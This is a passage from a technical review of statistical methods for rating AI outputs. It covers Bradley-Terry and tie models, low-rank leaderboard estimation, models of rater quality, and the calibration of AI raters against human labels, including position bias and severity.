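Giving each criterion to different people prevents one person's impression from affecting several scores. To avoid this problem, the organizers of the competition in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) used separate tasks for quality and naturalness. They also hid the input from people who rated naturalness. For AI raters, Sunkavalli found that scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the leftover correlations.

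Separate tasks cost more, though. At Ito and Kashima's rates, 10 cents buys either two joint evaluations or five separate scores, one for each criterion. The table compares the resulting error variances, again with shared and separate variances of 1.

| | Average over five criteria | Each single criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Two joint evaluations | 0.6 | 1 |
| Five separate scores, if impressions still affect them | 0.4 | 2 |
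| Five separate scores, if impressions no longer affect them | 0.2 | 1 |

Separate tasks give a better overall average. For a single criterion, they at best match the joint task, and only if they completely remove the effect of impressions. They are even less attractive for long AI outputs, because five people have to read each output instead of two. However, the calculation doesn't account for the fact that a halo can make raters give similar scores to criteria they would otherwise have scored differently, and more joint ratings won't recover that difference.

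Shuffling the criteria takes almost no effort but solves a smaller problem. If every form starts with fluency, each rater's opinion of fluency may influence their other scores. With a random order, this effect differs between raters and partly averages out. But the same impression still affects all of a rater's scores. Ito and Kashima shuffled the criteria in their joint tasks, and the variance between criteria was still much lower than in the separate tasks.

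An impression term requires no extra ratings and corrects the overconfidence that comes from counting one opinion several times. For an existing dataset, it is the only one of these three remedies available. For a new dataset, a reasonable compromise is to collect joint ratings for most outputs and separate ratings for a random sample of them. The sample shows how much scoring the criteria together changes the ratings.

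Neither design removes a halo effect that nearly all raters share. To correct for it in ratings of honesty or factual accuracy, experts need to check the claims in some of the outputs, preferably including confident and hesitant answers that are equally accurate. If ordinary raters score the confident answers higher for accuracy, an analyst can estimate the difference and subtract it.

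## How can preferences between two outputs be used?

Many platforms ask people which of two outputs is better instead of asking for scores. On Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, a user types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for one. MultiPref's annotators also chose between two responses, on each of three criteria.

Comparing two outputs removes the effect of a rater's severity, because a strict rater is equally strict about both. It doesn't remove the halo effect, because the rater's overall impression can differ between the two. Comparisons also help when scores bunch at the top of the scale, since two outputs that both earned a 5 may still differ.

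*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between scores and comparisons. Scores are quick to give and show whether an output meets a standard, while comparisons separate the best outputs more finely but require people to keep two items in mind. Most of the studies it cites favour comparisons, though one reaches the opposite conclusion.

### From a score gap to a probability

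The share of comparisons that an AI model wins is a poor measure of its quality, because it depends on which opponents the model faced. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by giving each item a latent score. Suppose a rater's impression of an item is the item's score $\theta$ plus random noise, and the rater chooses the item with the better impression. If the difference between the two noise terms follows a logistic distribution, the probability of choosing A over B is

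$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A-\theta_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

A gap of 0.5 gives $1/(1+0.607)$, or 62%. Subtracting the rater's severity from both impressions would leave the gap unchanged. Some papers write the same model as a ratio, $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) gives both forms, which are equivalent if $\lambda = e^{\theta}$.

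The model can predict comparisons that nobody made. If A leads B by 0.5 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 1.5 and should win 82% of the time.

Some comparisons are more useful than others for estimating the gap between two items. Fisher information measures this usefulness, and for one comparison it equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first item wins.

| Score gap | Probability that the better item wins | Information |
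|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 |

With $n$ comparisons of one pair, the standard error of the gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability that one output is preferred to the other. A hundred comparisons give a standard error of 0.20 if the outputs are evenly matched and 0.47 if the gap is 3. At a gap of 3, it would take about 550 comparisons to bring the standard error down to 0.20.

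### Only differences can be estimated

Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the gaps between them, so scores of 1, 0 and −1 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 11, 10 and 9. Analysts choose one version by adding a constraint. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) mentions two common ones: making the scores sum to zero and setting one item's score to zero.

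Each context needs its own constraint. Suppose people compare AI models on maths and on poetry, always within one subject. Adding 2 to every maths score would change no prediction, so we can't tell from the votes whether the models are better at maths or at poetry. If people only compare responses for harmlessness, we also can't tell whether both responses in a pair are harmful. That would require absolute scores or comparisons with a response of known quality.

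People usually compare two responses to the same prompt. If a prompt has only two responses, the votes determine only the difference between their scores, not where either falls on a scale shared with responses to other prompts. Arena avoids this problem by scoring AI models instead of outputs, because the same model appears in thousands of comparisons.

Even within a context, an item that has won all its comparisons has no finite best estimate, since a higher score always fits better. A prior or a penalty keeps the estimate finite. For example, *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), which describes a benchmark of creative ideas, penalizes large scores and requires the scores to sum to zero.

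A single score per item also can't represent a cycle in the majority's preferences. Suppose three raters rank three outputs in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three outputs the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance for every pair instead of the observed two-thirds. A model with two taste factors per rater can reproduce all three orders.

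### Ties

The basic model does not allow for ties, so analysts handle them in several ways. The benchmark of creative ideas leaves them out of the main fit. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) counts each tie as half a win for each side. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) replaces each tie with two comparisons, one won by each side.

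Davidson's model, from 1970, gives ties a probability of their own. In the ratio notation, the three outcomes have these relative weights:

$$A \text{ wins}: \lambda_A \qquad B \text{ wins}: \lambda_B \qquad \text{tie}: \nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}$$

Each probability is the corresponding weight divided by the sum of the weights. The parameter $\nu$ sets how common ties are, and $\nu = 0$ gives the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A wins 40 comparisons, B wins 20, and 40 are ties.

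| Treatment of ties | Estimated lead of A | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Half a win each | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Two opposite comparisons | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | 0.27 |

Counting each tie as two opposite comparisons turns 100 votes into 140, so the standard error is too small. With only one pair, Davidson's model gives the same gap as leaving ties out. It helps when many pairs share one $\nu$, because a tie is then evidence that the two items are close. In this example $\nu$ is 1.41, so two equal items would tie 41% of the time, and items with a gap of 3 would tie 23% of the time.

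A tie doesn't always mean that two items are nearly equal, though. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that these models come from settings where ties were a minority of outcomes and occurred between evenly matched players. If a rater mostly has no preference on a criterion, they may not have been thinking about it. For example, someone comparing two soup recipes for harmlessness will probably call it a tie, which is weak evidence of how the two AI models would handle a dangerous request.

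Some datasets also record the strength of a preference. MultiPref, for example, uses a five-point scale. An ordered-logit likelihood can model these ratings if its cutpoints apply to the difference in quality between two outputs rather than to the quality of one. Versions of Bradley-Terry for ordered responses date back to at least 1986, according to the references in the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026).

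### Should scores be turned into comparisons?

Turning scores into wins and losses discards information. Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2026), in *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with scores of 0 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C. B beats both A and C, and the two wins look identical even though C's score was much closer to B's. They prove that, in their model for scores with at least three levels, replacing scores with their order loses Fisher information about every parameter, even if the order includes ties.

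Converting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into preferences produces many ties. Chen and colleagues show that if the ratings are independent, the tie parameter $\nu$ is at least 2, so two equally good items tie at least half the time.

The practical loss can be small. In simulations with five-level scores, Chen and colleagues compared how well models predicted which of two items a new person would prefer. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Their model of the scores got 0.1449, Davidson's model got 0.1451, and the true probabilities would have got 0.1441. Their model had an advantage because the simulated data came from it.

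They then fitted the models to the ratings of 170 people and tested them on another 64, all of whom had rated the same five films. The model of the scores did much better than a ranking model on pairs of films that were about equally popular. However, their ranking model didn't allow ties, so they broke ties with a fixed sorting rule. For any given pair of films, this rule may have favoured the same film in every tie, which would distort predictions most for evenly matched pairs.

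These results are about converting existing scores. They don't show that asking for scores is better than asking for comparisons, because people may judge more carefully when they see two outputs side by side.

### Using scores and comparisons together

Scores and comparisons can inform the same latent factors. Let $\eta_{ijk}$ be the predicted score in the model with severity and taste:

$$\eta_{ijk} = \mu - s_i + b_j + c_k + \sum_{r} u_{ir}v_{jr}m_{kr}$$

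Each type of data then has its own likelihood. A score is normally distributed around $\eta_{ijk}$ as before, and a choice between outputs $j$ and $l$ depends on the difference between their predictions:

$$P(i \text{ prefers } j \text{ to } l \text{ on } k) = \sigma\left(\beta\left[b_j-b_l+\sum_r u_{ir}m_{kr}(v_{jr}-v_{lr})\right]\right)$$

The overall mean, the rater's severity and the criterion's level cancel. Comparisons therefore help estimate output quality and taste, but we need scores to estimate how strict a rater is or whether an output is good in absolute terms. $\beta$ converts rating points to the logistic scale, and the model can learn it from outputs that have both scores and comparisons.

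The posterior is proportional to the prior times both likelihoods. If the noise is normal instead of logistic, the Gibbs sampler can handle votes the same way it handled ordered scores. For each vote, it draws an unobserved difference between the impressions of the two outputs, which is positive if the first output won and negative if it lost.

In the example from the first section, raters P and Q left outputs A and B tied, with a standard deviation of 1.73 points for the difference. Suppose a third person compares A with B directly and prefers A, and each impression has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point. The estimate moves to 1.07 points in A's favour, its standard deviation falls to 1.36, and the probability that A is better rises from 50% to 78%. If the third person had instead scored both outputs with the same noise, the standard deviation would have fallen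 to 1.10. Scoring both outputs cancels the person's severity, as a direct comparison does, but also shows how large the gap is.

In their SCoRa model, Fageot and colleagues instead treat a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item with a learned threshold score $\theta_0$. An item above the threshold tends to get a favourable rating. They compute a MAP estimate, and the model has no terms for raters' severity or differences in taste.

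In simulations with 100 items and a fixed budget, mixing ratings and comparisons did not improve SCoRa's results when both cost the same and the pairs were random. Mixing helped when comparisons cost three or eight times as much as ratings, the accuracy of the top items mattered most, and the initial ratings determined which items to compare. In the most favourable case, the correlation with the true scores, weighted towards the top items, rose from about 0.6 with either type alone to over 0.9 with a mixture. This result hardly changed as the share of the budget spent on comparisons varied from 10% to 90%.

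That case had a budget of 100,000 ratings, or 1,000 per item, far more than the two or three that an AI output usually gets. The comparisons-only design also had no initial ratings to guide its choice of pairs, so some of the improvement may come from choosing pairs well rather than from mixing two kinds of data.

### A low-rank table of scores

A leaderboard with one score per AI model hides differences between tasks, but separate scores for every task and criterion require many more votes. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* addresses this by replacing the single score with a low-rank tensor $T$. If the dimensions are AI models, tasks and criteria, then

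$$P(a \text{ beats } b \text{ on task } t \text{ and criterion } k) = \sigma(T_{atk}-T_{btk})$$

The scores of all the AI models sum to zero for each combination of task and criterion. The paper gives the tensor a Tucker structure, assuming that a few abilities, such as reasoning and coding, explain most of a model's results.

The table in the main real-data example covers 30 AI models and 10 tasks. After the constraints, scoring each model separately on each task leaves 290 free values, while a rank-3 table has 108. In the rank-3 table, votes on coding help estimate a model's maths score, because its coding and maths scores depend on the same factors.

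The paper's aim is a confidence interval for a chosen quantity, such as one model's maths score or the probability that it beats another model at maths. A low-rank fit alone doesn't provide one, and its estimates can be biased. The paper therefore corrects the fit in these steps:

1. Divide the votes at random into several groups (six in the simulations).
2. Set one group aside and fit the low-rank table to the rest.
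3. For each vote in the group set aside, compute the error, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability.
4. Multiply each error by a weight that reflects how strongly that vote bears on the quantity of interest.
5. Add the average weighted error to the initial estimate.
6. Repeat for every group and average the results. The spread of the weighted errors gives the standard error.

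Setting votes aside matters because a model's errors are artificially small on the votes it was fitted to.

The simplest case is estimating the gap between two AI models. Suppose the initial estimate is 0.4, which predicts that the first model will win 59.9% of the time, but it wins 66 of the 100 votes set aside. The average error is 0.061. Dividing this by the information in one comparison, 0.24, gives a correction of 0.26, which raises the estimate to 0.66. A 66% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.66, so one correction has removed almost all of the bias.

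With many models and tasks, the weights depend on how much information the votes carry about every allowed combination of scores. The efficient version of the method computes these weights by solving a large system of equations, and in large samples it gives the narrowest possible intervals under the model's assumptions. But when close and lopsided matches carry very different amounts of information, errors in these equations can grow with the size of the table.

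**Score whitening** avoids the inversion by dividing each vote's error by that vote's information. In a match between equals, this gives +2 for a win and −2 for a loss. With a gap of 3, it gives +1.05 when the favourite wins and −21 when it loses. The average is still zero if the model is right, but one upset can move the estimate a lot. Whitened estimates are therefore more stable to compute but have wider intervals.

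**Inverse-probability weighting** corrects for uneven sampling. Whitening alone assumes that every pair of AI models and every task is equally likely to appear, but popular models appear in far more Arena votes. The weighted version divides each vote's contribution by the probability of sampling its combination of models and task. If one combination appears one-seventh as often as another, each of its votes gets seven times the weight. These probabilities can be estimated from the votes if they are unknown. Every combination must have a reasonable chance of appearing, because weighting can't replace missing votes. The weights also don't correct for who chose to vote, which a later section covers.

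### Results on simulated data and Arena votes

The main simulations had 200 AI models, 200 tasks, a true rank of 5 and 60,000 votes, or about 300 votes per task for 19,900 possible pairs of models. Fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each task gave an average score error of 2.69, compared with 0.28 for the low-rank fit.

However, the separate fits are a weak baseline. Their relative error (the overall size of the errors divided by the overall size of the true scores) was 4.01, while setting every score to zero would have given 1. Even a simple prior would probably have improved the separate fits greatly.

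The intervals worked well in most simulations. For a single score, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 94% of 500 runs, and the typical standard error was 0.38 for the efficient version and 0.48 for the whitened one. For the probability that one model beats another, coverage was lower, at 89% and 91%, but rose to 90% and 93% with 80,000 votes. With uneven sampling, coverage for a single score stayed around 94%, and using estimated rather than known sampling probabilities made almost no difference.

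For the real-data test, the researchers selected 81,150 Arena votes on the 30 most frequent models. The largest task category had about seven times as many votes as the smallest. They treated separate fits to all the votes as the truth, then drew smaller samples 500 times and tried to recover four quantities. The table shows the results averaged over these quantities.

| Votes in the sample | Standard deviation, separate fits | Standard deviation, efficient low-rank | Coverage, separate fits | Coverage, efficient low-rank |
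|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,230 (20%) | 0.160 | 0.129 | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| 8,115 (10%) | 0.298 | 0.203 | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| 4,058 (5%) | 0.379 | 0.252 | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 1,623 (2%) | 2.245 | 0.408 | 94.7% | 91.5% |

The low-rank method was more precise at every sample size, and its advantage was largest with the fewest votes. The whitened version did much worse. With 20% of the votes, its estimates of Gemini 2.5 Pro's maths score had a standard deviation of 0.355, compared with 0.199 for separate fits and 0.151 for the efficient version.

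The coverage figures treat the full-data result as the truth, and that result includes each sample's own votes. With 20% of the votes drawn without replacement, an estimate's typical distance from the full-data result is about 11% smaller than its distance from the true value. Intervals that cover the true value 95% of the time would therefore cover the full-data result about 97% of the time, so the low-rank method's 95.4% is slightly too low. Part of the shortfall may come from treating separate fits as the truth, since the real table isn't exactly low-rank.

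Neither test includes a baseline that shrinks each task's scores towards the AI model's overall score, which would be a fairer comparison than unpenalized separate fits. The main experiments also use two-way tables of models and tasks, so they don't test the method on several criteria.

### Corrected estimates or posterior sampling?

The one-step method produces intervals without a prior, while a Bayesian model could produce them by sampling from the posterior of the same low-rank table. Both approaches assume that the table is close to low-rank, that the logistic curve is right and that votes are independent once the scores are known. The last assumption fails if a few people cast many votes and share a particular taste. A Bayesian model can include terms for raters, but the published one-step method has none.

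The guarantees for the one-step method hold in large samples. They also require that the initial fit is accurate for every score, the rank is correct, and no single model or task dominates the factors. The simulations had about 30 votes per free value in the table, and the smallest Arena sample had 15, where coverage had already fallen. In the earlier example with three ratings per output, a CP model had only two scores per factor value, so there's little reason to trust large-sample intervals there.

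Posterior sampling works with any amount of data, though with few votes its intervals depend heavily on the prior. It doesn't require knowing how the platform chose the pairs, provided that the choice depended only on information in the model, such as earlier votes. For a leaderboard with tens of thousands of votes, it should give similar answers to the one-step method, which avoids long chains and convergence checks. For sparse ratings of single outputs, posterior sampling seems the better choice.

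### When raters differ in quality

Some people vote carelessly. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, introduce BBQ, a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model with a quality $q_r$ between 0 and 1 for each rater. With probability $q_r$ the rater makes a real judgement, and otherwise they flip a coin:

$$P(r \text{ ranks } A \text{ above } B) = q_r\,\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B}+(1-q_r)\,\frac{1}{2}$$

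For two items with a gap of 0.5, a perfect rater chooses the better one 62% of the time and a rater with $q_r = 0.5$ chooses it 56% of the time. The second rater can never exceed 75%, however large the gap. When the two items are equal, a vote from this rater carries $q_r^2 = 0.25$ times as much information as a perfect rater's vote, so four such votes give as much information as one from a perfect rater.

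The model has a gamma prior on each $\lambda$ and a beta prior on each $q_r$. Aczel and colleagues fit it with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

1. For each vote, compute the probability that it was a real judgement, given the current estimates. Suppose the gap is 3 and $q_r$ is 0.8. A vote for the favourite is real with a probability of 88%, and a vote for the underdog with a probability of only 28%.
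2. Update the scores and rater qualities, counting each vote in proportion to that probability.

Each iteration raises the posterior density or leaves it unchanged, though the algorithm may stop at a local maximum. Like BPMR, BBQ therefore produces a MAP estimate and doesn't average its rankings over the posterior.

Aczel and colleagues compared it with a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model that treats all raters alike and with Crowd-BT, an older model of rater quality fitted by gradient descent. They resampled the raters in each dataset up to 10,000 times and counted how often each method identified the best item. Six of the eight comparisons are below.

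| Dataset | Raters | Bradley-Terry without rater quality | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE (AI models) | 1,977 | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| MT-Bench (AI models) | 65 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConHa (image compression) | 40 | 57.3% | 66.6% | 77.1% |
| IHQ, screened raters (image compression) | 50 | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| IHQ, unscreened raters | 62 | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| IHQ, all raters | 112 | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

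The screened raters in the IHQ dataset had passed tests of their eyesight and display. Adding the unscreened raters more than doubled the data, but the model without rater quality then identified the best item less often than it had with the screened raters alone, while BBQ lost hardly any accuracy. When all the raters were good, as in the screened group, modelling their quality made almost no difference. With few raters or few votes per rater, BBQ performed about the same as the model without rater quality, because there was too little data to tell careful raters from careless ones.

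The benefit was mostly limited to finding the best item. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was between 0.920 and 0.922 for all three methods on the full IHQ data. The reference ranking was an external leaderboard for HUMAINE and IHQ. For the other datasets, it was the ranking from the full data, so those results measure stability rather than accuracy.

Tuning also explains some of the difference. In a separate test of the priors on the full IHQ data, a much stronger prior on the scores increased how often the simpler model found the best item from about 77% to at least 99.5%. The overall ranking became slightly worse. On ConHa, the same change increased how often the model found the best item from 57% to about 72%, still below BBQ's 78%. Two of BBQ's three creators worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the IHQ study, as they disclose.

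Aczel and colleagues describe BBQ's uncertainty estimates as well calibrated, but they tested this only on simulated votes between two equal items. They computed a 99% interval for each item's score and counted a false alarm when the two intervals didn't overlap. BBQ and Crowd-BT had false alarms in slightly under 1% of trials, and the model without rater quality in about 0.1%. The correct rate depends on how the errors in the two scores are related. If the scores must sum to zero, correct intervals would fail to overlap 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the correct rate is only about 0.03%, and a rate near 1% would mean the intervals are too narrow. The test also doesn't show how often the intervals contain the true scores of unequal items.

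BBQ has no taste factors, so it can treat raters with minority preferences as careless, just as reliability models for scores can. Some unscreened raters agreed with the final ranking less than half the time, and BBQ reduced their influence regardless of why they voted as they did.

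## Can AI raters fill the gaps in human ratings?

AI raters can score every output, which people rarely have time to do. For the audit of essay scoring mentioned earlier, Sunkavalli collected 110,571 responses from 12 AI models for about $460, or 0.4 cents each. To fill the gaps in its rating tensor with AI ratings, a team needs to model how they relate to human ratings, because AI models don't judge outputs exactly as people do.

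### AI ratings first, human ratings second

*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* relates the two with a CP factorization whose dimensions are AI models, prompts and raters. The quality of AI model $i$'s response to prompt $j$, as rater $k$ perceives it, is

$$\psi_{ijk} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} g_{ir}\,p_{jr}\,u_{kr}$$

This output's factors are the products $v_{ijr} = g_{ir}p_{jr}$. All people count as a single rater, $k = 0$, and every other rater is an AI model with particular instructions. The tensor has no separate dimension for criteria, but the instructions partly take its place, since one AI rater may check facts while another judges tone.

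Each rater also has their own thresholds in an ordered-logit likelihood like the one described earlier for scores from 1 to 5. When a rater compares two responses, the likelihood uses the difference between the two responses' values of $\psi$, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

The fitting has two stages:

1. Fit the factors of the AI models, prompts and AI raters, and the AI raters' thresholds, to the AI ratings alone.
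2. Freeze the model and prompt factors, and fit only the human rater's factors and thresholds to the human ratings.

The output factors are already known by the second stage, so the second stage is an ordinary regression for ordered scores. With 10 factors and a five-point scale, it has 14 unknowns (10 weights and 4 thresholds). Learning 10 factors for each of 695 prompts from human ratings would add 6,950 unknowns.

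The second stage can reverse an AI rater's preferences. Suppose response X has output factors of 1 and 0.2, and response Y has 0.6 and 1. An AI rater that weights both factors equally gives X a value of 1.2 and Y a value of 1.6, so it usually prefers Y. If the human labels imply weights of 1 and −0.2, the values become 0.96 and 0.4, and people should prefer X about 64% of the time.

### Results with a tenth of the human labels

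The researchers tested the method on three existing datasets, using 10 factors throughout.

| | Gecko | BigGen Bench | LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Images | Text | Text |
| AI models evaluated | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Prompts | About 1,000 | 695 | Nearly 5,000 |
| Human labels | About 18,000 comparisons | 2,780 scores | Nearly 5,000 votes |
| AI raters | 8 | 15 | 24 |

The AI raters for BigGen Bench were models from several developers. For the other two datasets, every AI rater was the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with different instructions. For LMArena, which consists of votes from Arena, the model was told to play 12 characters, including a fact-checker, a teacher and a beginner. Each character compared pairs of responses and also scored single ones. To score a response, the model wrote a checklist for the prompt and counted how many items the response satisfied. It did every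 rating eight times.

The paper compares the method with three baselines fitted to human labels. The first gives each AI model one score for all prompts, which is the Bradley-Terry model if people compare two responses and can't declare a tie. The second adds factors for each prompt. The third, used only on LMArena, takes its initial prompt factors from a language model trained for that purpose. For each of several amounts of human data, the researchers randomly split the labels into training and test sets 30 times.

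The new method generally predicted the test labels better on all three datasets. The paper shows the losses only in graphs. On Gecko, the second baseline also did well once it had enough labels, probably because Gecko has about 18 comparisons per prompt. AI ratings therefore seem most useful when people have rated each prompt once or not at all.

None of these baselines uses AI ratings, so the comparison shows that AI ratings contain useful information, but not that factorization is the best way to extract it. A better test of factorization is to compare it with a regression that predicts human labels directly from the AI raters' scores. The paper includes such a regression in an appendix, again only as a graph.

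The method could distinguish between AI models within narrow categories of prompts using 10% of the human labels, which is fewer than two per prompt on Gecko and fewer than one for every two prompts on BigGen Bench. For example, the image generators Imagen and SDXL tied on 10 prompts about complex compositions, but Imagen was significantly worse on 11 prompts about counting several kinds of object. The rankings were broadly the same with all the labels. This only partly confirms the results, because both analyses use the same frozen factors and would share any errors in them.

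Some categories of prompts don't support a single ranking. The paper measures how closely the factors of a category's prompts point in the same direction and compares the result with random groups of prompts. Ten multi-step tasks in BigGen Bench were clearly more alike than random groups (p = 0.001), but ten honesty tasks were no more alike than chance would explain (p = 0.73). A single honesty ranking based on those ten tasks would probably mix several abilities.

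The researchers also hid all the human labels for one AI model at a time and predicted its average score or win rate from AI ratings. They report a strong correlation with the true results. But Gecko and BigGen Bench have only four AI models each, and a random ranking of four models is correct one time in 24. The LMArena test is more informative because it has ten models. The prediction also assumes that people and AI raters disagree about the new model in the same ways as they did about the old ones. If the new model has a style that AI raters like and people don't, the data won't show it.

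### Why the intervals are too narrow

The method's 95% interval for the human rater's view of an output is

$$\hat\psi_{ij0} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{v_{ij}^\top\hat\Sigma\, v_{ij}}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of human labels and $\hat\Sigma$ describes the uncertainty in the human rater's weights. When the paper reports many intervals at once, it replaces 1.96 with a larger number so that all of them should be right together about 95% of the time.

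The formula treats the output factors $v_{ij}$ as exactly known. In a rank-1 example, suppose the AI ratings give an output a factor of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.3, and the human labels give a weight of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1. The formula uses only the error in the weight, so it gives an interval from 0.60 to 1.00. Including both errors gives a standard error of about 0.26 and an interval from 0.29 to 1.31. The narrow interval would contain the true value only about 55% of the time. Quadrupling the number of human labels would halve its width and reduce its coverage to about 31%, because the error in the output factor would stay the same.

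The paper calls the assumption mild because AI ratings are cheap enough to collect in large numbers, but says the intervals can be too optimistic when AI ratings are limited. On LMArena, more AI ratings may not be enough. Each prompt has responses from only two of the ten AI models, so the ten factors for a prompt depend on how those two responses compare. The paper still estimates the difference between Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro on every prompt, even though neither model answered most of them.

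The paper finds Llama significantly better on about 8% of prompts. On another 24%, the interval for the difference includes zero, and it concludes that Llama could replace Gemini on all 32% "with no loss in performance". This doesn't follow, because an interval that includes zero may also include a large advantage for Gemini. Collecting less data would widen the intervals, so by this reasoning Llama could replace Gemini on more prompts.

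**Fine-tuning makes the intervals harder to interpret.** In an optional third stage, the method adjusts all the factors to fit the human labels, stopping when predictions for a validation set no longer improve. This often makes predictions more accurate, especially when there are a few human labels per prompt. But the formula for the intervals assumes that the output factors are fixed, and after fine-tuning they depend on the same labels as the human weights. The formula also assumes that the weights maximize the likelihood, which early stopping prevents. The paper recommends fine-tuning only when accurate predictions matter more than valid intervals.

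Using a joint posterior would remove the need to choose. This would mean putting priors on all the factors and fitting the human and AI ratings together, by sampling as in BPTF-MC. Intervals would be wider for prompts with fewer or less consistent AI ratings. Human labels could still correct a prompt's factors, as they do in fine-tuning, but the intervals would account for the correction.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Ordered scores require extra steps in the Gibbs sampler or a switch to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and each pass would have to process hundreds of thousands of AI ratings. The AI ratings may also overwhelm the human ones if the model wrongly treats the AI raters' errors as independent, because BigGen Bench has 15 AI raters for every human score. A compromise that needs less computation is to repeat the first stage on many random resamples of the AI ratings, fit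 the human weights each time, and measure uncertainty by the spread of the predictions. That would include the first-stage error without letting human labels change the prompt factors.

A joint model could also represent people individually. Treating them all as a single rater turns differences in taste into noise. If half of the voters like long answers and half dislike them, the human weight on length will be near zero, as if everyone were indifferent to length. Strict and generous people also share one set of thresholds, which matters for the BigGen Bench scores but not for comparisons, where severity cancels out. To handle several criteria, an analyst could include a separate human rater for each, such as "people judging helpfulness" and "people judging harmlessness". The paper doesn't test this.

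### Combining human and AI verdicts

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bayesian model that combines verdicts on pairs of outputs, where each verdict is A, B or a tie. Each pair has one number, $\theta$, for how much better A is and another for how likely a tie is. The model represents each person individually with a confusion matrix, as in the Dawid-Skene model.

AI raters have a position bias $\beta$, a tendency to favour whichever output comes first. To measure it, the researchers show each pair to the AI rater in both orders. Ignoring ties, the log-odds of choosing A are

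$$\text{A first: } 2(\theta+\beta) \qquad\qquad \text{A second: } 2(\theta-\beta)$$

The average of the two depends only on $\theta$, and their difference depends only on $\beta$. If A were only shown first, a preference for A would look the same as a preference for the first position.

Position bias can be large. On pairs of news summaries, the estimated bias was −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative values favour the summary shown second. With a bias of −2.35, a rater comparing two equally good summaries chooses the second 99% of the time when the verdict isn't a tie. When shown pairs in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second both times for 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times for only one.

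Zhang and colleagues then tested whether AI verdicts help predict human ones. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the summaries, and GPT-4o-mini was the AI rater. For each person, the model used the other people's verdicts, the AI rater's, or both to predict that person's verdicts on test pairs.

| Evidence | Accuracy for experts | Accuracy for crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| People and AI | 65.3% | 42.3% |
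| AI only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| People only | 43.7% | 68.9% |

Adding the AI rater raised prediction accuracy for experts by 22 percentage points but lowered it for crowdworkers by 27 points, to little better than guessing among three options. To find out why, the researchers trained the confusion matrices with and without AI verdicts, then made predictions from human verdicts alone. The matrices trained with AI verdicts gave an accuracy of 67.0% for experts and 43.3% for crowdworkers. So most of the AI verdicts' effect came from training, where they changed how much weight the model gave each person's verdicts.

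Without the AI rater, the five crowdworkers outnumber the three experts and dominate the consensus. The AI rater tends to agree with the experts, so adding it moves the consensus towards them and makes the crowdworkers look unreliable. Zhang and colleagues defend this as a consequence of not letting the larger group decide, which is reasonable if experts are the better judges of a summary. But the model has only one underlying preference for each pair, so it can't represent two groups that want different things. A model with taste factors for each person might predict both groups well.

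The model did better on MT-Bench, a set of AI conversations, where its accuracy was 71.3% and the best baseline's was 67.2%. The test set had only about 61 pairs with two human verdicts each, so the difference is about five correct predictions.

Zhang and colleagues use the most probable preference for each pair instead of sampling from the full posterior. When they update a person's confusion matrix, they treat the most probable verdict as certain, even if its probability is only 40%. The reported uncertainty is therefore probably too small, as in the two-stage factorization.

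### AI raters as measuring instruments

Position bias is one of several ways AI raters differ from people and from each other. Sunkavalli's pre-registered audit tested AI raters for the errors that exam boards look for in human markers. Twelve AI raters scored 977 Portuguese student essays on five criteria, three times each. The largest effect was severity. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient AI rater scored 30 points above the human marks on average, and the strictest scored 189 points below them.

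Correlation doesn't measure this. All 12 AI raters had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks, so they looked about equally good by that measure. But on the English essays, the highest and lowest average scores among the AI raters were 15–33% of the scale apart, depending on the set of essays, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

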